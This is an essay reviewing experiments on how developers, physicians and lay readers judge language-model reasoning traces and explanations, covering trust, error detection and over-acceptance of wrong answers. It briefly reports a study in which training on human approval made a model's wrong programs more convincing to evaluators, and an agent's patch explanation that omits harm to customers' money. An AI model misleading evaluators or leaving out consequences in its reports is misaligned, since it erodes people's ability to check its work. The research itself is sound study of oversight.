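Yin and colleagues collected 3,376 reasoning traces from a May 2025 version of R1 and the smaller model, on tasks that included writing programs and fixing bugs. They classed 2,452 as valid, meaning that the reasoning was consistent and moved coherently towards a solution, and 924 as invalid, though an invalid trace could still end in a correct program. Three language models judged each trace three times, and two people decided the cases where the votes were not clear enough.

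The invalid traces tended to reopen decisions without settling them. In debugging, 20.0% of R1's invalid traces went from a check back to the design and then into comments on the reasoning itself. Only 2.7% of valid ones did. Valid traces more often wrote some code, checked it and finished (21.7% compared with 4.0%). For the refund bug, the difference might look like this in two invented traces:

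- **Valid:** The payer is missing. Which orders are affected? Only those from customers without accounts. Checkout isn't saving their ID, so save it there. Try a new order from one of them: the refund goes through.
- **Invalid:** The payer is missing. Add a check for that. Or find the payer by email? Emails can change. Perhaps the database should refuse such orders. Wait, that might be too strict. Back to the check. Or use the email after all.

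R1's invalid traces were also longer, averaging 6,609 tokens compared with 3,690 for valid ones. When R1 had to write a new program, invalid traces averaged 17,163 tokens and valid ones 7,102. At roughly three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, an average valid trace would take about 11 minutes to read, and an average invalid trace for a new program would take about 50 minutes.

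A developer could treat this kind of circling as a warning without following every step. But some of it is useful. When the researchers stopped models after detecting such patterns, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 7.4 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

A trace can also be wrong without going in circles. The one behind the bad refund patch is short, consistent and direct, so a judge who saw only the trace might well call it valid. But the agent had a false belief about a file it never opened. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have missed subtle errors, which are the ones a developer would most need help with.

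### Inline explanations in code review

In a code review, a developer decides whether a proposed change should go into a project. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o review nine real proposals to a popular Python project and recommend accepting or rejecting each one. They recruited 34 programmers online, about half of whom worked as developers, and asked them to decide on all nine. Each participant saw three proposals with only the recommendation, three with review comments added, and three with comments plus explanations attached to particular pieces of code.

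| | Recommendation only | With comments | With comments and inline explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (out of 5) | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Recommendations followed | 68 of 102 (67%) | 91 of 102 (89%) | 79 of 102 (77%) |
| Median time per proposal | 132 seconds | 124 seconds | 130 seconds |

Participants trusted the system most with inline explanations but followed its recommendations most with only the comments. Two differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons: compared with the bare recommendation, inline explanations increased trust and comments alone increased agreement.

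The experiment measured trust and agreement but not whether anyone found defects. GPT-4o's recommendation always matched the project's real decision, so participants had no wrong recommendation to catch, and a system that made people agree with everything would have scored perfectly on agreement.

Gao and colleagues suggest that inline explanations gave participants more to scrutinise and therefore more to object to. If so, the scrutiny didn't bring them closer to the project's decisions, because every disagreement departed from one of those decisions. For example, one participant thought that GPT-4o's argument was plausible but contradicted its recommendation, and accepted a change that the project had rejected. Accepting it wasn't necessarily a mistake, since projects can turn down good code for other reasons. The drop in agreement from 89% to 77% may also be due to chance, and a fault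 in the randomisation made some proposals appear more often in one format than in another.

Participants probably did not read all of the explanations. The comments averaged 320 words, and the inline explanations, which appeared only when a participant moved the mouse over highlighted code, added another 473. Reading both at 250 words a minute would take just over three minutes, but the median participant spent 130 seconds on a proposal, including the time to read the code and type a reason for the decision. Some of the extra trust may therefore have come from seeing that detailed explanations existed.

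In an experiment reported in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), expert developers who saw a language model's review found more minor issues but no additional serious ones. They weren't faster or more confident, and the review changed which parts of the code they paid attention to. Even a review whose comments are all correct can therefore do harm, if it draws an expert's attention to variable names and away from a serious bug.

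### Judging wrong output with an explanation beside it

Kaufman and Murali tested what programmers do when a model's output is wrong. Their 86 participants, two thirds of them professional developers, read short Python functions that they could assume were correct. Each function came with an assertion, a line of code that raises an error if the function's result breaks a rule. Language models had written the assertions, half of which were wrong, and participants judged whether each one described its function correctly.

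They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the wrong ones, so they accepted the other 51.0%. This gives a rough sensitivity of

$$d' = z(73.9\%) - z(51.0\%) = 0.64 - 0.03 \approx 0.6$$

The programmers could tell correct from incorrect to some extent, but they leaned towards accepting. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether or not they judged correctly.

The hardest case involved a function that returns the items two lists have in common, without repeats. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it correctly returns [1]. The wrong assertion gave [1, 1] as the expected result, so it would have reported an error in a working program. Only 10% of participants noticed the mistake, while 92% recognised the correct assertion for the same function.

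Most of the assertions had a comment beside them describing the rule in plain English. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve judgement. Incomplete comments, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, seemed to make it worse. Participants were right 54.3% of the time with incomplete comments and 62.7% with no comment. The researchers call this difference anecdotal, but participants were significantly less accurate with incomplete comments than with complete ones, and significantly more confident than with none.

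A comment can be incomplete without saying anything false, so a reader who checks each claim may find nothing to correct. The closing explanation of the refund patch is likewise accurate about the crash but doesn't mention the customers' money. The comments themselves, however, were only about a sentence long and described a rule without arguing for it, so they are much better evidence about the short explanations agents attach to their work than about reasoning traces.

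Readers may also think an explanation helps them because it is clearly written. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), a language model rewrote Python's error messages for programmers of varying skill. The programmers rated the new messages as more readable and less demanding, but did not fix significantly more bugs or fix them faster.

### Novices and professionals

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), an experiment on debugging with GPT-4o mini, gives some support to the idea that expertise protects developers from misleading suggestions. Some of the model's suggestions looked reasonable but led programmers in a fruitless direction. Experts could often tell that something was wrong and ignored them, while novices were at serious risk of failing the task. The sample was small, and programmers without the model did as well or better on most measures.

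Kaufman and Murali found no such advantage. Neither general experience nor skill in Python predicted how well participants judged the assertions. Most participants had programmed for at least a year, so the results are weak evidence about complete novices. Experts also lacked much of what they normally use to debug a familiar program, such as knowledge of its history and the chance to try things out, because everyone had to judge an unfamiliar function by reading it.

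Expertise may help more before the agent writes anything. In the Microsoft study, developers who had recently contributed more to a project gave the agent expert information in 70% of their requests for code, compared with 48% for the others. Participants solved 14 of the 22 problems where they supplied such information and 2 of the 7 where they did not. This is weak evidence, because there were few problems and they may have differed in difficulty. But it fits the refund case, where a developer who remembered the change to checkout could have mentioned it at the start and probably avoided the wrong diagnosis.

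Relying on an agent may also leave people less able to check its work. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) compared people who built a website with a coding agent with people who used a chatbot but wrote the code themselves. The agent's users did better on the first task but understood their code less well. They were no better than the chatbot's users at extending their code later without the agent, yet people preferred the agent.

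### Persuaded by the trace, or not reading it

A developer who accepts the refund patch may have believed the agent's reasoning or may never have read it. The second seems the greater risk when traces are long. Engineers told Catalan and colleagues that they read the reasoning mainly when something had gone wrong, and a developer who spends two minutes on a review can't read a trace that takes ten. This evidence is indirect, because it consists of engineers' own accounts and reading times estimated from text length.

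Persuasion matters more for short explanations, which people do read. Participants in the assertion experiment took about 20 seconds longer with an accurate comment than with none, so they were probably reading it, but they did not judge significantly better. Haste also played a part, as those who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 for those who accepted one. Training can also make wrong programs more convincing. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues found that evaluators with limited time accepted more wrong programs from a model after the researchers had trained it on human approval.

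Better displays could get more developers to read what an agent did. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people who had used coding agents answered questions about agents' work, some from the ordinary log and some from a visual version. They were faster and more accurate with the visual version. However, the questions told them what to look for, and a developer reviewing a plausible patch would not know that.

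However, easier reading may not improve judgement much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* summarises three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, who found that people had trouble verifying an agent's work from a basic record of its actions. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

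## How reasoning traces affect lay readers

Physicians, mathematicians and developers can often check a model's answer against what they already know. Lay readers usually know too little to do that, so their decisions show more clearly how the reasoning itself affects readers. The lay readers studied aren't a cross-section of the public, though, since every participant in two of the studies below had a university degree.

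### Judging answers to problems they can't solve

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately chose problems too hard for most of their participants. They took questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology and recruited high-school graduates to judge R1's answers. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

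One question asked for the value of

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

The numerator has the same value at x and −x, and the fractions 1/(1+eˣ) and 1/(1+e⁻ˣ) add up to 1. Dividing by the denominator therefore halves the integral of the numerator, which gives π²/4 − 2, the answer R1 selected.

About 25 people saw each of five versions. One group saw only R1's answer. A second group also saw the raw trace, in which R1 applied the shortcut, wrote "But wait: Is that property always valid?" and proved it again. A third group saw GPT-4o-mini's summary of the trace. The other two groups saw explanations that DeepSeek-V3 wrote from the question and the answer alone. One group read an argument that the answer was right, and the other read arguments for and against it.

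The last column below is a rough d′, the measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Trace summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

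Seeing the trace raised people's acceptance of right answers by about 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong answers at 54%. One-sided explanations raised both, but acceptance of wrong answers rose by only four points. The figures for traces therefore don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that both traces and one-sided explanations made people accept more answers whether or not the answers were right.

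Measured by d′, people told right answers from wrong ones just as well with the trace as with the two-sided arguments, although the abstract calls the two-sided arguments the only format that improved this ability. The main difference was that the two-sided arguments made people more cautious, so they accepted fewer answers, both right and wrong, than readers of the trace. That caution is useful when a wrong answer would be harmful.

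Some criticism of an answer may have little to do with that answer, however, because a model can list possible mistakes for any answer. For the integral, the arguments against R1's answer listed mistakes that R1 had not made, such as getting the sign of one term wrong and ending up with option B.

Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements. A rough 95% interval for the trace's gain in d′ over the answer alone is −0.1 to 0.9, even before accounting for each person making several judgements. The trace may therefore have helped a lot or not at all, and it could have raised or lowered acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 14 percentage points.

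#### Readers who found the trace helpful

After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They called 83% of the one-sided arguments helpful but only 56.5% of the traces, although the traces were the only text R1 wrote while working out its answer. The paper's percentages imply these counts for the group that saw traces:

| Reader's opinion of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
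|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |

Readers who felt they understood the trace accepted almost every answer, as the persuasion view predicts. Their d′ was about 0.2, compared with 0.8 for readers who found the trace unhelpful. But readers rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

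### Solving problems with a trace on the screen

Fernandes and colleagues asked 559 people to solve ten problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with a chatbot available. Such problems need careful thought but no specialist knowledge. One quoted Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and asked which statement was most like it. One option was that jumbo shrimp may not actually be very big.

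| | Answer only | Trace summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (out of 10) | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Score participants thought they had | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Both kinds of reasoning raised trust by about 0.2 points but did not raise scores. The result for summaries is more reliable because GPT-5 answered the questions in both the summary and answer-only groups.

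Participants who saw the model's full reasoning trace scored lower than those who saw only its answers, possibly because they copied more of the answers. The models got five of the ten problems right, so a participant who copied every answer would have scored 5. The answers-only group beat that score by 1.18 points and the full-trace group by 0.46. In the full-trace group, 35% reported relying mainly on the model for answers, compared with 27.5% of the group that saw summaries. One participant wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested".

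This evidence against full traces has two weaknesses. The traces came from gpt-oss-20b, which is smaller than GPT-5 and may have answered participants' follow-up questions less well. The full-trace group also had to press a button to see the model's answer. The researchers added it to make people think for themselves first, but it could have had other effects.

None of the formats helped people recognise their own mistakes. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants were only about five to seven points more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, and this gap didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who thought they had done well scored barely higher than people who thought they had done badly.

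#### How demanding raw traces are

Lay readers find raw reasoning traces hard to assess. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate reasoning about which facts in a short passage were true at the same time. Each person saw only one kind of text. R1's raw traces scored 3.46 out of 5 for how well readers understood them, while summaries of the same traces scored 4.55. For mental demand, the traces scored 4.65 and the summaries 2.87.

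Fernandes and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant difference in workload between full traces, summaries and answers alone. Their participants could skim the trace and press the button, while the raters had to read closely enough to judge whether any steps were missing. About 10% of the full-trace group still complained about length or confusion, and one asked the model to "dumb it down".

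### Certainty and trust

A model's stated confidence can matter to lay readers as much as its argument. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) showed 68 people a model's answers to easy factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The model correctly answered no, with a rationale that was either sound or flawed. The flawed version placed Miami in California, then noted that the city lies on the Atlantic. The researchers also ended some rationales with a sentence expressing high certainty or some hesitation.

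| | Answers accepted | Trust in the information (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed rationale | 86% | 3.81 |
| Sentence expressing certainty | 96% | 4.14 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 3.97 |
| Sentence expressing hesitation | 84% | 3.75 |

Whether a rationale expressed certainty or hesitation changed acceptance by 12 percentage points, while the quality of its reasoning changed it by 8. The researchers had added the sentences expressing certainty or hesitation to both sound and flawed rationales, so readers could not use them to distinguish the two. Whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or only on request made no significant difference.

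Lay readers noticed some of the bad reasoning. But anyone who rejected the Miami answer because of its rationale rejected a correct answer. If the other questions followed the same pattern, the fall from 94% to 86% means people became less accurate, and we can't tell from it whether they would resist a wrong answer supported by a good argument.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found that a confident tone made readers less likely to report errors in an explanation but did not change how much they trusted it. When the explanation used words such as "definitely", 40.5% of readers reported an error, compared with 50.4% when it used words such as "might". These averages seem to include explanations that had no errors, so part of the difference could come from fewer false alarms.

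The two experiments may have found different effects on trust because of their designs. Sun and colleagues showed each participant certain, hesitant and neutral versions, which made the contrast easy to notice, while Park and colleagues showed each participant one explanation in one tone. In a study outside problem-solving, people discussed personal problems with a chatbot, and their trust in it depended on whether it displayed any thinking and whether that thinking was supportive or expert in style (*Watching AI Think*, 2026).

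### Errors that lay readers notice and miss

Park and colleagues mainly studied which errors readers catch. They recruited 800 online workers and showed each one a picture with a short text, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and a prompted explanation. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had left out a necessary step (an omission), added a contradiction or invented a detail (a hallucination).

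The examples below are invented. The picture shows a park bench with a litter bin beside it, the text reads "Ana leaves her lunch wrapper on the bench", and the verdict is "unacceptable".

| Version | Invented explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Ana leaves litter on the bench. She could easily have used the bin beside it. Someone else will have to clear up. | 15.5% |
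| Omission | Ana leaves litter on the bench. Someone else will have to clear up. | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | Ana leaves litter on the bench. There is a bin beside it, so she had nowhere to put the wrapper. Someone else will have to clear up. | 69.0% |
| Hallucination | Ana leaves litter on the bench, next to a sign that forbids it. Someone else will have to clear up. | 66.3% |

Readers were worse at detecting omissions (d′ about 0.7, after correcting for false alarms on sound explanations) than contradictions (about 1.5) or hallucinations (about 1.4). A reader can point to a contradiction or an invented sign. The version with the omission contains no false sentence, and a reader who sees the bin in the picture may supply the missing step without noticing. Park and colleagues suggest that people assume such missing steps were too obvious to mention.

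In some cases, those readers could be right. A moral argument has no fixed list of necessary steps, so part of the low detection rate may reflect disagreement about what counts as an omission. But the six AI models the researchers tested also had the most trouble with omissions, catching 30% to 68% of them, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions.

The researchers also used GPT-5.2 to look for errors in unaltered explanations from the six models. Omissions were the most common kind, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. R1's failure to mention heparin for the blocked leg artery was an omission, as was the refund patch's failure to mention the customers' money. Lay readers are therefore worst at finding the type of error they will probably encounter most often.

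#### Trust and agreement with the verdict

Readers' trust in the model correlated strongly with their agreement with its verdict (r = 0.82). Readers who reported more errors tended to trust it less (r = −0.45). People who missed a planted error rated their trust in the model at an average of 3.12 out of 7, about the same as people who read sound explanations (3.23), while those who caught the error gave an average rating of 1.99.

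This may be because readers who already shared the model's view checked its argument less carefully, or because finding an error turned readers against the verdict, or both. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show that agreement reduces attention. If it does, that would be a particular danger for a lay reader who asks a model to confirm a hunch.

### Simple problems in different formats

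Lay readers catch far more errors when they can do the problem themselves. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 125 people on school arithmetic. One problem was to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom ten tiles wide and twenty tiles long, with six-inch tiles. Anyone who remembers that two tiles make a foot can multiply 5 by 10 and check the explanation against the result.

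Participants read ten explanations, decided whether each was correct and marked the faulty step if there was one. They succeeded 73.5% of the time with ordinary step-by-step text. Diagrams of the same reasoning, which readers could step through, raised the rate to 85.6% and slightly reduced the time they took.

More structure doesn't always help readers. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats of GPT-5's reasoning on arithmetic, factual and logic questions, with 50 participants recruited in university classes. The explanations averaged fewer than four steps, and some contained one planted error.

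| Format | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors located | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Most common result of several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |

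The most popular format, a plan followed by a solution, was one of the worst for finding errors. A tidy plan may reassure readers that the method is right and draw their attention away from the arithmetic. But the format people most often named as best for locating errors, the series of smaller problems, came second in practice.

The differences in false alarms are weak evidence. Each participant judged each format once in this part of the study, so 7.7% and 20.8% probably represent about two and five false alarms. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, and could have found an error by noticing that one version gave a different number from the rest, which an ordinary user with only one version can't do.

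#### Checking a step and knowing what it did

Readers can check the arithmetic in a trace without learning how the model used it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a trace affect later ones. They used real traces from R1 and Qwen-3, another open-weight model. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one. They then asked 80 people with degrees which of four earlier sentences the later one depended on.

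In one trace, the model works out how far a man called James runs in a week. It later writes "Each sprint is 60 meters." The model wrote something different there only after the researchers deleted "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." A reader might expect the 60-meter sentence to depend instead on the one that first gives the length of a sprint.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Education and experience with AI made no difference. The test suggests that readers who can follow every step of a trace still have a poor idea of which steps influenced the model's answer. It doesn't show that the traces misled anyone about the answers, which were all correct, and changing one sentence may not affect the result.

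### Difficulty, ability and length

The two experiments with full traces had opposite results. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the trace judged about 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 54% for people who saw only the answer. In the LSAT study, people who saw full traces scored lower.

Much of the difference is probably due to how well each group could perform without the trace. The high-school graduates were close to guessing when they had only R1's answer, so they had little judgement of their own for a trace to replace. The LSAT participants could think the problems through, so a trace that replaced their own thinking would have lowered their scores.

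Palod and colleagues also asked people how well they knew each problem, and the results fit this explanation. Among people who said they couldn't solve a problem, accuracy was 58.9% with the trace and 46.7% with only the answer. Among people who said they knew the answer immediately, it was 63.6% with the trace and 80.0% with only the answer. These subgroups are small and self-reported, so the apparent harm to the second group may be due to chance.

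Difficulty also helps explain why lay readers spot errors well in some experiments and are easily misled in others. They found 95.5% of the planted errors in GPT-5's plain reasoning about simple questions, but rejected only 46% of R1's wrong answers to the entrance-exam questions when they saw its traces. The errors also differed, since researchers had planted a single clear mistake in the simple explanations, while R1 made its own errors, which may have run through the whole argument.

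None of these experiments varied difficulty and ability separately, and the two are hard to separate because a problem's difficulty depends on who is reading it. Familiarity with a type of test also isn't the same as ability. In the LSAT study, the 39 people who had taken the real exam scored slightly lower than the others (5.56 compared with 5.95).

Length accounts for less of the disagreement. On the entrance-exam questions, the full trace did at least as well as a summary of under 250 words. In the comparison of six formats, all the explanations were short, yet the share of errors that readers located ranged from 52.2% to 95.5%. The longer text did clearly worse only in the LSAT study, where it also came from a different model. Length has a stronger effect on how tiring people find the reasoning. These experiments probably understate that effect, because school arithmetic and exam questions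 produce much shorter traces than R1's coding problems.

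## Expert and lay trust compared

High-school graduates who read R1's traces rejected only 46% of its wrong answers to hard exam questions, while First Proof's referees rejected or sent back 22 of 39 research proofs. The difference may not come from the referees' training, because the two groups also read different texts with different errors, and the referees had days to judge them while the graduates had only minutes.

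Few studies directly compare expert and lay trust in AI. None seems to have given both groups the same raw reasoning trace, in any field. The closest studies used prompted explanations or finished answers.

### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair comparison, experts and lay readers would read the same traces and have the same amount of time. They would also need a task that both groups can attempt, such as saying whether they believe the model's treatment plan, since most lay readers can't write one themselves.

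Experts usually know more already, so their sensitivity (d′) will be higher with or without the trace. Researchers could allow for this by showing a random half of each group only the answer. Suppose the trace raises d′ from 1.5 to 1.9 among experts and from 0.2 to 0.6 among lay readers. The experts make far fewer mistakes, but the trace has improved sensitivity by 0.4 in both groups.

Researchers also need to separate the ability to detect errors from a general reluctance to accept advice. In the invented example below, both groups judge the same 100 answers, 80 of which are right.

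| | Lay readers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 72 of 80 (90%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 14 of 20 (70%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| d′ | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Mistaken judgements | 22 | 32 |

Experts and lay people tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well. Experts make more mistakes overall because they reject 24 right answers, though that may be the safer kind of mistake. The results for wrong answers alone would make experts seem much harder to fool.

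Real data can mislead in the same way. Crowd workers judging hotel reviews kept their right answers against wrong advice 71.9% of the time, while Chanda and colleagues report 64.6% for physicians who used CORA. But d′ was about 0.04 for the crowd workers and 0.7 for the physicians, who took up far more of the right advice. The tasks had almost nothing in common, so this comparison doesn't show how expertise affects trust in general.

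### Skin diagnosis by the public, students and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a direct comparison of expert and lay trust. It is the source of the claim that physicians resist wrong advice about skin disease better than lay people do. An image classifier diagnosed photographs of skin. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, others saw a heatmap or similar images, and others read explanations written by GPT-4V. The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis and asked it to explain why, so these were prompted explanations, not traces of the reasoning that produced the diagnosis.

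| | General public | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 623 | 153 |
| Task | Choose between melanoma and a harmless mole | Type up to three diagnoses |
| Classifier's accuracy on the cases shown | 83% | About 79% |
| Accuracy alone | 69.7% | 11.5% (first diagnosis) |
| Accuracy with the classifier | 75.8% | About 33% (first diagnosis) |

#### The public

Among lay people, written explanations changed accuracy the most, whether the classifier was right or wrong. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points with an explanation and by 8.6 with the prediction alone. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with an explanation and by 14.6 with the prediction alone.

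These figures allow a rough estimate of d′, on the assumption that people alone would have been right 69.7% of the time whether or not the classifier was:

- Written explanation: z(83.1%) − z(51.4%) = 0.96 − 0.04 ≈ 0.9
- Prediction only: z(78.3%) − z(44.9%) = 0.78 + 0.13 ≈ 0.9

The explanations therefore seem to have made lay people more willing to agree without improving their judgment, as the persuasion view predicts. In one case the classifier misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Participants had just read a tutorial that listed asymmetry among the signs of melanoma, so the explanation matched what they knew.

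Average accuracy still rose because the classifier was usually right. Based on these figures, adding written explanations to its predictions would lower average accuracy only if the classifier were right less than about 58% of the time.

#### The physicians

The model's wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues call the physicians' expertise a "cognitive firewall". In Zewe's article for MIT News, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the model against it, while a lay person may use the explanation to form an opinion.

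That is plausible, but the accuracy figures are weak evidence for it. Physicians were right only 11.5% of the time on their own, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points as the public's did. The open-ended task also hides most of the harm. A physician who typed one wrong disease and then switched to the classifier's wrong disease would show no change in accuracy, whereas a lay person choosing between two options goes from right to wrong by switching to a wrong prediction.

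The physicians also left a lot of good advice unused. They put the right diagnosis first in about 33% of cases, although the classifier predicted it in about 79%. Even if all their correct answers came from those cases, they would have put the classifier's correct prediction first in only about 42% of them. This looks at least partly like scepticism. Xu and colleagues don't report how often physicians typed the classifier's wrong diagnoses, so nobody can calculate d′ from the published results.

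The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks are not directly comparable. The explanations also differed, because the researchers asked GPT-4V to write for a lay person in one study and a medical reader in the other. They therefore gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the classifier more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. This is the paper's best evidence that expertise protects people from the classifier's errors.

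Part of that evidence uses a doubtful measure. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were never right when the classifier was wrong. The share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13). But the measure also counts people who ignored the classifier and didn't know the disease. A physician who ignored the classifier and had 11.5% accuracy would get two or three of these cases all wrong about 70% to 80% of the time. Students probably know less dermatology, so more of them would be classed as deferential even if they followed no more wrong advice.

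### Physicians' and the public's trust in medical answers

Other comparisons use answers shown without a reasoning trace. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten lay people rate the same 90 answers from three models to 30 patient questions from an online forum. The raters didn't know which model had written each answer. The physicians scored qualities such as medical accuracy and potential harm, while the lay people scored trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on the answer. This design can test whether lay people trust the answers that physicians consider accurate, but it can't show which group trusts the models more, because the groups rated different qualities.

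In a survey for *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 63% to 70% of the public said they trusted language models at least somewhat for information on subjects such as health, law and elections. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) surveyed clinicians in several countries. Of the 67 whose level of trust it reports, 30 had high trust in the output of AI tools, 25 had moderate trust and 12 had low trust.

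If "moderate" trust means about the same as "somewhat", 82% of these clinicians trusted the tools, a higher share than among the public. The comparison is shaky because the surveys used different questions and more than half of the clinicians used AI every day. In the UK survey, use of language models was the strongest predictor of trust, so the clinicians' answers may reflect how often they use the tools more than their medical training.

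### Knowing a fact that the model lacks

An experiment from November 2025 isolates one part of expertise, which is knowing something relevant that the model doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) gave 752 online participants such a fact and varied how much of the model's reasoning they saw (*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*).

Participants played hiring managers. For the first 20 candidates, they and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the model did not. A formula determined who was worth hiring:

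$$\text{log-odds of hiring} = \text{constant} + 1.0 \times \text{education} + 1.2 \times \text{experience} + 1.5 \times \text{fit}$$

The missing score was therefore the most important of the three. Participants didn't see the formula and had to work out from ten past decisions what mattered. They first judged each candidate alone, then saw the model's recommendation and decided again. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

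| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the model, extra fact | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Accuracy gained from the extra fact (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

People in every group used the extra fact, but those who saw reasoning agreed with the model more and gained less from it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made people rely less on what they knew. They also found that reasoning modestly improved accuracy for the first 20 candidates, so part of the smaller gain comes from a higher starting point, and the loss is probably smaller than the last row suggests.

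The text was also more one-sided than a real trace. The researchers took Gemini's reasoning and had a model rewrite it as three reasons for the final decision, or one reason in the brief version. The prompt for the longer version asked for text that sounded as if the writer was still working out the answer, but it did not ask for any reasons against the decision.

One candidate scored 1 for education and 3 for experience. The model recommended against hiring on the grounds that the company had rejected someone with the same experience and a much better education. This was sensible given the model's information, which did not include personality fit. If the candidate scored 5 for personality fit, the recommendation might be wrong even though every sentence supporting it was true. Reading the reasoning more closely would not help, because the participant already knows what is missing and has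 to decide how much it matters.

A physician may be in a similar position if a patient turns pale after someone has typed the notes into the model. But the physician also knows what the change might mean, which of the model's steps it undermines and what to check next. Participants in the experiment had only a number and ten examples, and they got no feedback on their decisions. About 61% had some hiring experience, but that can't have helped much because a formula set the right answers.

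Chen and colleagues suggest that domain experts could be harder to sway because they are more confident in their own knowledge, or easier to sway if the reasoning contains authoritative jargon from their field. Their experiment can't show which is the case.

### Knowing about language models

A person can also understand language models well but know little about the subject they are asking about. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT with GPT-4o, which usually explains its answers. Some had only heard of language models, while others considered themselves experts on them.

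Each participant had three questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. The researchers would have replaced any question a participant could already answer, but nobody knew any of the answers. Therefore, although the participants differed in their knowledge of AI, none knew enough about the subjects to answer the questions unaided.

| ChatGPT's first answer | Cases | Participant's final answer agreed | Average confidence when they agreed (out of 7) |
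|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 | 33 | 5.97 |
| Wrong | 13 | 9 | 6.15 |

People were about as confident in the wrong answers they accepted as in the right ones. With only 13 wrong answers, the study can't show whether those who knew more about AI accepted fewer of them.

Two cases suggest that knowing language models contradict themselves may prompt someone to look for contradictions, but isn't enough to determine which answer is right. One participant with technical knowledge of the models noticed that ChatGPT had given two different years for Tesla's first car, and kept asking until they reached the right answer. Another, who knew less about the technology, accepted a wrong answer to a puzzle about a Go board, then found the mistake by checking a source.

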